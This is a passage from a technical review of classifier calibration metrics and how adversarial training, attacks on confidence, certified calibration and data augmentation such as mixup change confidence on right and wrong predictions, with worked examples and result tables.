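A calibrated classifier makes about one error per hundred predictions at confidence 0.99, so each such error counts as 100. An error at 0.9 counts as 10. For a calibrated classifier, the total should be about $n$, the number of predictions, and the ratio of the total to $n$ (CSR) should be about 1. A CSR of 10 means a calibrated classifier would need ten times as many predictions to produce these errors. Of the three invented classifiers in the previous section, A and B are calibrated and have a CSR of exactly 1, while C has a CSR of 0.42.

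The CSR reacts strongly to errors that barely affect the ECE. Among 1,000 predictions, one error at confidence 0.9999 adds 10 to the CSR but can add no more than 0.001 to the ECE. Martin-Maroto and colleagues computed the CSR for boosted decision trees on 15 datasets. It was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets without recalibration, on none after Platt scaling, and on ten after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression replaces confidences with a rising step function fitted to held-out data, and if the top step contains no errors in that data, it assigns a confidence of exactly 1. A single error at that confidence on new data then increases the CSR enormously.

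In the CSR, as in signed calibration error, overconfidence at one level of confidence can offset underconfidence at another. The score is also very noisy when confidences cluster near 1, as they often do in neural networks. In two of the paper's simulations of perfectly calibrated classifiers with such confidences, its standard deviation averaged more than 10. The paper also converts the score into a "risk probability", which is one minus a p-value, not the chance that the classifier is overconfident.

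A classifier can have a CSR of 1 and still give every input the same confidence, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues pair CSR with confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of total confidence that goes to correct predictions. Classifiers A, B and C are all 90% accurate, but their confidence-weighted accuracies are 0.900, 0.936 and 0.925. At a given accuracy, this measure is higher when correct predictions get more confidence than wrong ones, but it can miss overconfidence. For example, isotonic regression had the highest average on the 15 datasets. The same weighting extends to other metrics, including the AUC for telling one class from the rest. On the real datasets, it changed the AUC only slightly and sometimes lowered it.

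### Confidence on errors is not overconfidence

Another common summary is confidence on errors, the mean confidence of the wrong predictions. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) and *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) both call it "overconfidence", but it can be high for a calibrated classifier and low for one whose average confidence exceeds its accuracy.

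The exact relation takes two lines. Let $e$ be the error rate, $a = 1-e$ the accuracy, $m_w$ the mean confidence on wrong predictions and $m_r$ the mean confidence on right ones. The overall mean confidence $\bar c$ is a weighted average of the two, and subtracting the accuracy from it gives

$$\bar c = e\,m_w + a\,m_r$$

$$\bar c - a = e\,m_w - a\,(1-m_r)$$

Mean confidence minus accuracy equals the error rate times the mean confidence on errors, minus the accuracy times the average amount by which confidence falls below 1 on correct predictions. This difference is the signed calibration error. Positive and negative gaps can cancel in it, so its absolute value is at most the ECE, as Wenger and colleagues proved.

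Classifiers A and B are both perfectly calibrated and 90% accurate, but A's mean confidence on its errors is 0.90 and B's is 0.576. For both, the error rate times this confidence equals the accuracy times the mean shortfall from full confidence on correct predictions: 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.9 × 0.10 for A, and 0.1 × 0.576 = 0.9 × 0.064 for B. The ECE is only an upper bound on the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Classifier C's mean confidence is just 0.012 below its accuracy, but its ECE is 0.052 because it is underconfident on most inputs and overconfident on the rest.

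In an accurate network, the right predictions dominate this sum. At 95% accuracy, lowering the confidence on errors by 0.19 changes the overall gap as much as lowering the confidence on right predictions by 0.01. A training method can therefore fix average overconfidence by slightly lowering confidence on every prediction, without better separating errors from right predictions. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that many calibration methods align average confidence with accuracy while making this separation worse.

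### AUROC, risk-coverage curves and AURC

AUROC directly measures how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It needs no threshold, and it stays the same if the confidences change but their order doesn't. Temperature scaling preserves that order with two classes, but with more it can swap some pairs. For example, logits of 2, 0 and −10 give a confidence of 0.881, and logits of 2.5, 0 and 0 give 0.859. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.982 and 0.987, which reverses their order.

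AUROC ignores how many errors a classifier makes. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors and has an AUROC of 0.80. A change in training then adds 50 new errors, all with lower confidence than any correct prediction. The AUROC is now about 0.90, the average of 0.80 and 1, although the classifier is wrong twice as often. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) warn about this problem in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, go further and argue that these AUROCs can't be compared between networks at all, because each network has its own set of errors to detect. That seems too strict if the accuracies are reported too, but a rise in AUROC is not good evidence of improvement when accuracy falls.

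A risk-coverage curve also accounts for accuracy. It plots the error rate among accepted predictions as they are accepted one at a time, from most to least confident. The area under the curve (AURC) is its average height. With five predictions and one error, the error rates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5 if the error is the least confident prediction, for an AURC of 0.04. If the error is the most confident prediction, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, for an AURC of 0.46.

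AURC depends on both accuracy and how well confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones. It equals the error rate $e$ on average if confidence carries no information, and $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$ if every right prediction ranks above every wrong one. The second value is 0.0013 at a 5% error rate and 0.0052 at 10%. So a method that only makes the network more accurate will lower AURC without improving the ranking. This problem disappears when two classifiers are equally accurate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that one then has the better risk-coverage curve throughout if and only if it has the better ROC curve throughout.

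Jaeger and colleagues regard the mixture as an advantage because preventing and detecting errors both help avoid unnoticed mistakes. Two years later Traub and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, objected to how AURC weights errors. An error near the top of the confidence ranking affects almost every point on the curve. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the weight of an error as $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of predictions with lower confidence. An error at the edge of the most confident 1% has weight 4.6, while one at median confidence has weight 0.7.

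AURC weights confident errors so heavily that it can depend on a handful of images. In a CIFAR-10 comparison by Traub and colleagues, the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC, because the other method made a few extremely confident errors on images that turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

Their replacement, AUGRC, averages $W/n$ over all levels of coverage where AURC averages $W/H$. It depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

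$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

In the before-and-after example, if all confidences above 0.9 count as tied with each other, and all those below 0.9 do too, retraining lowers AUROC from 0.77 to 0.72 and raises AUGRC from 0.012 to 0.030, so both measures get worse.

### What a fair test needs

The retrained network should first be compared with the original network after temperature scaling. If scaling removes as many confident errors as retraining does, retraining may only have shrunk the logits. *CropCop* similarly warns against directly comparing its counts of confident errors with those of a reference network that uses temperature scaling. The retrained network should also be given its own temperature. Ashukha and colleagues show that ranking methods by log loss can be arbitrary unless each method has its own temperature. On ImageNet, averaging an ensemble's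 predictions over altered copies of each test image made its log loss worse before temperature scaling but better afterwards.

The images used to fit the temperature can't also be used to score it. Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on one half and score the other, then swap the halves. They repeat this five times and average the results. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) similarly fits its scores on 3,080 patients and evaluates them on another 3,081, then also tests them at outside hospitals.

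Two networks can still differ in how often they are confident after temperature scaling, so the next control is equal coverage. This means accepting the same number of predictions from each network, starting with the most confident, rather than every prediction above 0.9. In the invented example, the original network's top 9,200 predictions contain 200 errors, so its top 6,000 contain at most 200. The retrained network's top 6,000 contain exactly 200. Retraining therefore didn't reduce the number of errors at this coverage, regardless of how it changed the share of errors that are confident.

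On WiSig, a collection of signals from radio transmitters, *TrustAgent-RFF* adds checks that accept only 28.4% of the predictions with confidence above 0.9. The error rate is 45.4% among all of these predictions and 22.2% among the accepted ones. Per 1,000 confident predictions, accepted errors fall from 454 to 63. Most of this drop comes from accepting fewer predictions, since accepting 28.4% at random would leave about 129 errors. The checks still help, leaving about half as many errors as random selection would.

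A threshold meant for practical use has to be set before the test data arrive. *CropCop* sets its thresholds on validation data to target coverages of 80%, 90%, 95% and 98%, then applies each threshold once to the test data. Coverage on the test data can differ from the target, so it should be reported too.

Comparing networks before and after retraining on errors requires testing both on fresh inputs, drawn without regard to what either gets wrong, and counting each network's errors on those inputs. Testing the retrained network on the mistakes used in retraining mostly shows whether it has memorized them. Testing it only on old mistakes held out of retraining is not enough either. Any new network, even one trained the same way from a different random start, will get some of the old network's mistakes right and make new ones elsewhere, and this test would reveal the corrections but not the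 new errors.

Several training runs with different random seeds are necessary because two runs of the same method can differ in their confident errors. Bootstrapping, or resampling the test set, instead measures how much the results depend on which inputs happened to be in the test set. Traub and colleagues did both, drawing 500 resamples of each test set and averaging the metrics over five training runs in most cases.

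Confident errors are rare, so their counts are uncertain. If the count falls from 20 to 10 on separate test sets of 10,000 inputs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the method had no effect. Testing both networks on the same inputs makes the comparison more precise, since only the inputs on which they differ affect the result.

A count of zero errors also needs a confidence interval. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent predictions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound, $p \approx 3/n$. *I Know What I Don't Know* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on the 94 of 135 test cases that passed a confidence threshold of 0.9. For 94 cases, the upper bound is about 3%, which is higher than the 2.2% error rate on the whole test set. At a true error rate of 2.2%, 94 predictions would contain no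 errors about one time in eight.

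## Does adversarial training make a classifier less confident when it is wrong?

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less confident when it is wrong, but it also makes it less confident when it is right and adds errors on ordinary images. The main evidence in favor of adversarial training comes from Grabinski and colleagues. In 2022 they compared each of 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, with a normally trained network of the same architecture.

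### Seventy-one robust networks

They tested the networks on unaltered ("clean") images and on images altered by two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the gradients of the loss. The Square attack uses no gradients and instead makes random changes within the permitted range until the prediction flips. Most robust networks are trained against PGD or a similar attack, so the Square attack is a better test of whether their robustness extends to attacks they weren't trained on.

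On clean CIFAR-10 images, the normal networks were highly confident in nearly all their predictions, right or wrong. The robust networks were less confident in both their right and wrong predictions. Under the PGD attack, the normal networks were more confident when wrong than when right. The Square attack changed the mean confidences of the robust networks very little, but changed those of the normal networks a lot.

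Lower confidence on errors helps to catch them only if confidence on right predictions falls less. On clean images, the ROC curves of the two groups were on average very similar, so robust training had not improved separation. For six of the networks, the paper also gives AUROCs:

| Architecture | Training | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Normal | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
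| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial, modified pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Normal | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, learnable activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

For both architectures, the normal network had the best AUROC on clean images and by far the worst under PGD. An AUROC of 0.094 means that a random correct prediction gets higher confidence than a random wrong one less than one time in ten, so high confidence is a sign of error. The robust networks had higher AUROCs under attack than on clean images, probably because the attacks turn borderline correct answers into errors. The correct answers that remain have a wide margin, so they are easy to rank above the errors.

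The normal network's advantage on clean images is larger when accuracy is included in the comparison. The normal WideResNet classified 95.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the adversarially trained one without the learnable activation classified 89.7% correctly. With the AUROCs above, these accuracies give an AUGRC of 0.004 for the normal network and 0.016 for the robust one. Averaged over all thresholds, nearly four times as many errors would go unreviewed with the robust network.

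On ImageNet, the paper covers only five robust networks. They classified between 52.5% and 68.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 76.1% for a normal ResNet-50. The normal network also had the best precision-recall curve on clean images, which plots the share of accepted predictions that are correct against the share of correct predictions that are accepted. Some of its lead comes from higher accuracy, because the curve depends on accuracy as well as on how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. Under both attacks, the largest robust network did best.

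Several things other than adversarial training could explain the lower confidence on errors. Some of the robust networks, but none of the normal ones, were trained on extra data. The robust networks also come from dozens of papers with different losses and schedules, while the normal CIFAR networks were all trained the same way. Robust networks with the same architecture can be compared with the same normal network, so the 71 comparisons are not independent. Architecture also affects confidence, since two unusual designs had low confidence both with and without adversarial training.

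The two groups also make different errors. Most of the normal CIFAR-10 networks were about 95% accurate, while most of the robust ones were between 80% and 91%. The robust networks' extra errors are probably on borderline images, where most networks are less confident. If so, their mean confidence on errors would be lower even if both groups were equally confident on every error they share.

### A calibration error that can't be right

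For clean CIFAR-10 images, Grabinski and colleagues report a mean ECE of 0.67 for the normal networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The figure of 0.67 can't be an ECE in the usual sense. Binning only lets gaps cancel, so the ECE is never larger than the average distance between each confidence and its outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong:

$$\text{ECE} \le e\,m_w + a\,(1-m_r)$$

As before, $e$ is the error rate, $a$ the accuracy, and $m_w$ and $m_r$ the mean confidence on wrong and right predictions. At 95% accuracy, the first term is at most 0.05. An ECE of 0.67 would therefore require a mean confidence below 0.35 on right predictions, but the paper's plots show that these networks are highly confident. With a mean confidence of 0.98 on right predictions and 0.90 on wrong ones, the ECE could be at most 0.064. A few of the normal networks were less than 95% accurate, but their accuracy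 was not nearly low enough to explain an ECE of 0.67.

The figures under attack are just as strange. PGD leaves a normal network with very few right answers, so its ECE should jump from a few hundredths to roughly its mean confidence, but the reported mean ECE only rises from 0.67 to 0.68. It is unclear what these numbers measure, so they are not evidence that adversarial training improves calibration on clean images. Grabinski and colleagues also write that robust networks are not always better calibrated on such images.

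### Underconfident or overconfident?

Three other papers report more plausible calibration errors for both kinds of network on clean images. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) uses equal-mass bins. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) and the LiST paper (Chiron and colleagues, July 2026) use ordinary ECE.

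| Source | Network and images | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emde and colleagues | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 20.7% |
| Emde and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Obadinma and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Chiron and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 7.7% |

Adversarial training made calibration worse in three of the four cases, but the miscalibration was not always in the same direction. Emde and colleagues' robust networks were underconfident. One of their attacks, which raises a network's confidence in whatever class it already predicts, cut the calibration error from 20.7% to 11.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0% to 0.9% on ImageNet. The same attack should increase the error of an overconfident network.

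Chiron and colleagues' adversarially trained network was overconfident, with a signed error of +7.6%. Adding the signed error to the accuracy gives a mean confidence of about 97.7% after normal training and 94.6% after adversarial training. Adversarial training made the network more overconfident because it lowered confidence by about three points but accuracy by about six.

In a broader survey, *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) also found some evidence against the claim of better calibration. They evaluated 326 ImageNet networks and found that adversarially trained ones tended to have higher calibration error than their normal counterparts, which they contrasted with the 2022 result. However, they call this only a trend and leave it out of their stated conclusion, which is that adversarial training improves robustness and impairs accuracy.

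Robust networks can do better under attack. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) presents a training method for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, the method had the highest accuracy of those compared and a lower calibration error than the existing methods. These results are for attacked images, and most inputs to most classifiers are not attacked.

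### Why training on attacks flattens confidence

A small example shows where the underconfidence can come from. Suppose 90% of a set of blurred photographs show cats and the rest show dogs, and a linear classifier can't tell them apart. Let $z$ be the logit for cat minus the logit for dog. In a linear classifier, $z$ is proportional to the distance from the decision boundary, so an attacker whose budget is a fraction $k$ of that distance can change $z$ by $kz$. The attacker lowers $z$ when the label is cat and raises it when the label is dog, which makes the expected loss

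$$0.9\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{-(1-k)z}\right)+0.1\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{(1+k)z}\right)$$

Without an attacker, $k=0$ and the $z$ that minimizes the loss is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. This gives a confidence of 0.90, which is correct because 90% of the photographs are cats. If the attacker's budget is half the distance to the boundary, the best $z$ falls to about 1.63, a confidence of 0.84. At 80% of the distance or more, the best $z$ is zero and the confidence is 0.5. Since 90% of the unaltered photographs are still cats, the network is underconfident on them, and training against a stronger attack makes it more underconfident.

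The logits shrink because an attacker can change the output more when the function is steep. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general theoretical account, in which the predicted probabilities converge on the true ones under normal training but on a higher-entropy distribution, spread more evenly over the classes, under adversarial training.

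Mistakes limit logit growth in the same way during normal training, but adversarial training keeps producing new mistakes. Logits could still keep growing if the network eventually learns to classify the attacked training images correctly too. That may be why the robust network of Chiron and colleagues remained overconfident, although differences in the training attack could also be responsible.

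The adversarial training loss lowers confidence on inputs that are vulnerable to attack, whether the network classifies them correctly or not, so it doesn't target errors in particular. Stutz and colleagues changed the objective in 2020 to train directly for low confidence on attacked images.

### Inputs that are easy to attack

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) used an attack to look for the smallest change that would flip a normal network's prediction on each test image. They sorted the images by the size of that change, split them into ten equal groups, and compared confidence with accuracy in each group. They did this with one network on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

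The networks were less accurate and less confident on images that were easy to attack, meaning that a small change could move them across the decision boundary. But confidence fell less than accuracy, so the networks were generally most overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack. On the images that were hardest to attack, the calibration error was close to zero. ImageNet was a partial exception, because the networks were fairly well calibrated on its most easily attacked images. The predicted probabilities for easily attacked images also varied more across five training runs.

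This is a correlation between images within one network, so it doesn't show that making the whole network robust would improve its calibration. Qin and colleagues use label smoothing, rather than adversarial training, to take advantage of the correlation. Label smoothing makes training labels less certain. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, a label of 100% cat becomes 91% cat and 1% for each other class. Their method, AR-AdaLS, gives each group of training images its own smoothing strength.

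After every pass through the training data, the method compares confidence with accuracy on validation images of similar robustness, then adjusts the label's probability for the correct class:

$$\tilde p_{\text{new}} = \tilde p_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,(\text{conf} - \text{acc})$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, if a group has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.70, the label for the correct class drops from 1 to 0.985. The adjustments continue until confidence matches accuracy. Sorting the training images by confidence doesn't work, because after overfitting the network is nearly 100% confident on almost all of them. The images still differ in how easily they can be attacked, and Qin and colleagues found it sufficient to measure this once, on a separate normal network, before training began.

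AR-AdaLS improved calibration more than earlier forms of label smoothing on all three datasets, especially under distribution shift. It also improved the calibration of ensembles. Its advantage over adversarial training is that it lowers confidence only where validation data show overconfidence. Its weakness is that it applies the same smoothing to every image in a group, whether or not the network classifies that image correctly.

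### Temperature and the Lipschitz constant

If both robustness and calibration depend on how steeply the logits change, it might be possible to set them together. Chiron and colleagues attempt this with the Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how far the logits can move for a given change in the input:

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ also divides the network's Lipschitz constant by $T$, so rescaling a network to a new Lipschitz constant is a form of temperature scaling.

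Temperature scaling can't make a trained network more robust. Let $M$ be the gap between the logit of the correct class and the next highest logit, and let $L$ be the network's Lipschitz constant. A change of length $d$ in the input can close this gap by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,d$, so no change shorter than $M/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can flip the prediction. With a gap of 10 and $L = 32$, this certified radius is 0.22. A temperature of 2 reduces the gap to 5 and $L$ to 16, so the radius is still 0.22. Limiting $L$ during training can make the network more robust because it then has to learn a different function.

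A limit that is too high allows overconfidence, while one that is too low forces underconfidence because the logits can't rise steeply enough where the classes are distinct. LiST searches for a value in between. After each pass through the training data, it fits a temperature on held-out images and divides the limit by that temperature. This lowers the limit when the network is overconfident, which gives a temperature above 1, and raises it when the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the search settled at about 35, and starting points from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another.

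The last column of the table gives accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | ECE | Signed error | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.0% | 4.7% | +4.7% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.0% | 7.7% | +7.6% | 61.9% |
| Fixed limit, $L=1$ | 63.1% | 23.0% | −23.0% | 47.5% |
| Fixed limit, $L=128$ | 88.6% | 5.5% | +5.5% | 32.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 0.8% | −0.2% | 43.3% |
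| LiST with a larger margin | 76.9% | 1.2% | +0.1% | 53.0% |

LiST has the best calibration here, and a setting in its loss trades accuracy for robustness with little effect on calibration. It also guarantees that, for 34.5% of the test images, no change of length 36/255 or less can cause an error. PGD training provides no such guarantee, but at about the same clean accuracy it withstood the actual attack 61.9% of the time, compared with 43.3% for LiST.

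The calibration comparison gives LiST an advantage because only LiST used temperature scaling. LiST fits a temperature on held-out data after every pass, and the same data could have been used to correct the PGD network once at the end. LiST does show that a robust network can be well calibrated without a later correction. The comparison didn't measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones, so it doesn't show that LiST's confidence is any better at identifying errors.

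### Miscalibration that passes for robustness

Extreme confidence can also make a classifier look robust when it isn't. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. An attack on text replaces words or characters and measures how the classifier's probabilities change, so it works only if those changes are large enough to detect.

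If a two-class classifier makes a prediction with confidence 0.90, a change of wording that shrinks the gap between the logits by a tenth lowers the confidence to 0.878, and an attacker can see from the drop that the change helped. If all the logits are multiplied by four, the confidence starts at 0.99985 and the same change lowers it to 0.99963. The classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before, but the drop is about a hundred times smaller. The drop is also very small when the logits are scaled down so far that every class has almost the same probability.

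Raina and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, a language model, on the task of classifying Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows results for one word-substitution attack. In the last column, the attacker fits a temperature on labelled validation data, searches for adversarial examples on a copy of the classifier rescaled with that temperature, and then tries them on the original classifier.

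| Classifier | Mean confidence | Accuracy under attack | With calibration first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.1% | 20.4% | – |
| Normal, logits scaled up | 99.98% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Adversarial (DDi) | 99.97% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| Adversarial (PGD), normalized gradients | 99.96% | 64.5% | 25.2% |

Scaling up the logits nearly tripled the apparent robustness without changing any predictions. Two forms of adversarial training unintentionally had the same effect. Raina and colleagues traced this to a training step that normalizes the gradients, which makes the classifier extremely overconfident. Calibration removes most of the gain, leaving adversarial training with a real benefit of about three to five percentage points over the normal classifier.

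Ordinary calibration didn't expose the illusion of robustness in an extremely underconfident classifier, so the attacker had to search directly for the temperature that made the attack most successful. Raina and colleagues recommend temperature scaling in every test of robustness. This matters for any method said to improve both robustness and confidence, because a change in confidence alone could make the classifier appear more robust.

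They also found that training at a high temperature can give some real robustness. Training the normal classifier (with normalized gradients) at a temperature of 200 pushed its logits further apart. Its accuracy under the same attack, measured after calibration, rose from 21.4% to 31.5%, while its clean accuracy fell by one percentage point.

### Attacks on confidence alone

Robust training aims to keep an attacker from changing the label. An attacker can also leave the label alone and change only the confidence, which is enough to send a hospital's easy cases to the physician or to let the wrong ones through. Obadinma and colleagues adapted the Square attack and PGD for this purpose, accepting a change to an image only if the predicted class stayed the same. On CIFAR-100, their attacks did the following to a normal ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 88.1%:

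| Attack | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Lower all confidences | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Raise all confidences | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Lower confidence if right, raise it if wrong | 0.502 | 0.606 |

Measured by ECE, raising all confidences is the mildest of the three attacks, and Obadinma and colleagues note that it has little effect on an accurate network. But it is a serious attack when the concern is high-confidence errors. If the mean confidence is 0.996, at most 4% of predictions can have confidence below 0.9. The network gets 11.9% of its predictions wrong, so at least 7.9% of predictions are errors with confidence of 0.9 or more. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore miss at least 7.9 of the 11.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds of the errors.

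Adversarially trained networks are harder to manipulate in this way. When the attacker lowered confidence on right predictions and raised it on wrong ones, the ECE of three leading RobustBench networks for CIFAR-100 rose to between 0.209 and 0.248, compared with 0.606 for the normal network. Ledda and colleagues argue that this follows from the flattening, because an attacker with a limited budget can shift an adversarially trained network's uncertainty less in either direction.

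Adversarial training worsens calibration when nobody attacks. The three RobustBench networks had an ECE between 0.137 and 0.190 on clean images, and Obadinma and colleagues consider them unsuitable for tasks that depend on calibration. In Emde and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the robust network's calibration error was 20.7% with no attack, higher than the normal network's 18.8% under the worst of their attacks. Robust training helped more on ImageNet, where the worst attack of the same size raised the error to 47.2% for the normal network and 13.5% for the robust one.

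Training against attacks on confidence protected calibration less than ordinary adversarial training did. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the ECE under attack was 0.504 after training on calibration attacks and 0.431 after PGD training. The best defense for that network was compression scaling, which maps low confidences to higher ones and brought the ECE down to 0.218. It works because the network is usually right, so most low confidences under attack are too low. It should also raise the confidence of low-confidence errors, which makes it a poor choice where those errors are the main concern.

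*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) attributes the problem to the kind of example that adversarial training omits. Adversarial examples turn correct predictions into wrong ones, so training on them mainly corrects overconfidence. The paper constructs the opposite case, altered images that a network still classifies correctly but with very little confidence (2.3% in one example), and adds them to the training data. This addresses underconfidence in correct predictions, the fault that Emde and colleagues found in their robust networks.

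### Guarantees on calibration

Testing with known attacks can't rule out a stronger attack, so Emde and colleagues look for a limit on how bad calibration can get. They start from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. For each image, smoothing gives a radius within which no alteration can change the predicted class, and a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the confidence.

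The worst possible Brier score follows directly. An attacker does the most damage by pushing every right prediction down to its lower bound and every wrong one up to its upper bound:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_i^2\right]$$

For a correct prediction with confidence 0.9 and a lower bound of 0.7, the contribution grows from 0.01 to 0.09. For a wrong prediction with confidence 0.6 and an upper bound of 0.8, it grows from 0.36 to 0.64.

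The worst ECE is harder to find than the worst Brier score, because changing a confidence can move the prediction into another bin, where it may narrow or widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. Emde and colleagues therefore use a numerical solver to choose the bins and confidences together. The solver found calibration errors up to about 0.2 higher than a simpler gradient search did. Unlike the bound on the Brier score, however, this result is only approximate, and the true worst case could be higher.

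They then used these worst cases for training. Adversarial calibration training looks for the alterations that most damage the Brier score or the calibration error, in place of those that most increase cross-entropy. It then trains the network to classify the altered images correctly. Starting from smoothed networks that already had adversarial training, ten more passes through the data gave these approximate worst-case calibration errors on CIFAR-10:

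| Radius | Adversarial training | With Brier attacks | With calibration-error attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 27.8% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 49.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 56.4% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

The networks in each row have similar certified accuracy, so the gains at the larger radii did not come from giving up robustness. Some of the improvement may come from selection, since the table shows the best of 16 versions of each new method for each starting network. But Emde and colleagues report that further ordinary adversarial training could not reach the same calibration.

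Even the improved guarantees are weak. A radius of 1.00 corresponds to changing every color value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2% of its range. Against an attack of that size, the best network's calibration error could still reach 47%, and its predictions were provably correct on fewer than 40% of images. On ImageNet, the new training improved the results by only 1% to 2%.

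## How does data augmentation change confidence on right and wrong predictions?

Data augmentation usually lowers a network's confidence, and the drop can be largest when the augmentation softens the training labels as well as altering the images. Lower confidence helps an overconfident network but can make a well-calibrated one badly underconfident. The effect on wrong predictions is mostly unknown because most studies report only expected calibration error (ECE) or a similar metric.

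### Mixing images and labels

Mixup blends two training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and blends their labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j \qquad\qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The weight $\lambda$ is drawn at random for each pair from a Beta distribution with parameter $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is small, one image dominates most blends. The dominant image's average weight is 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.75 at $\alpha = 1$, where all values of $\lambda$ are equally likely.

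For the earlier blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, $\lambda = 0.7$ and the loss is $-0.7 \ln p_\text{cat} - 0.3 \ln p_\text{dog}$. If the network outputs the logits 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox, the loss is 0.77. Doubling the logits raises it to 1.22, whereas with a plain "cat" label the same doubling cut the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. The loss is lowest when the network gives 0.7 to cat and 0.3 to dog, so the network can no longer keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits.

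Mixup caps confidence only on blends, so a network that could infer $\lambda$ from every blend could still be certain about an ordinary photograph. In practice, mixup also lowers confidence on ordinary photographs. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) separates mixup into random noise that averages to zero and a fixed part that shrinks every image and label toward the average of the training set. The fixed part applies label smoothing to every training image, whether clear or blurred. With ten equally common classes and $\alpha = 1$, it lowers the correct class's label from 1 to 0.775 and gives 0.025 to each of the others.

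CutMix pastes a rectangular patch of one image onto another and splits the label between their classes by area. If a patch from a dog photograph covers a quarter of a cat photograph, the label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog, even if the patch shows only grass. In *OA-CutMix*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call such labels "ghost labels". On ImageNet, they found that the patch contained no part of its object in 13.3% of blends and completely hid the other image's object in another 3.7%. These hidden objects still received 45% of the label on average.

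AugMix mixes an image only with altered copies of itself. It applies several operations, such as rotation, averages the results with random weights, and blends that average with the original. The image keeps its original label, and an extra loss term encourages the network to give similar outputs for the different versions. AugMix can limit overconfidence by making the training images harder to memorize, even though it never explicitly trains the network to be unsure.

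### The early case for mixup

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, were the first to study mixup's effect on calibration. They found that it improved calibration on several image collections, including ImageNet, and on three text datasets. Their results for a ResNet-18 already showed the danger of using too much:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
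|---|---|---|---|---|
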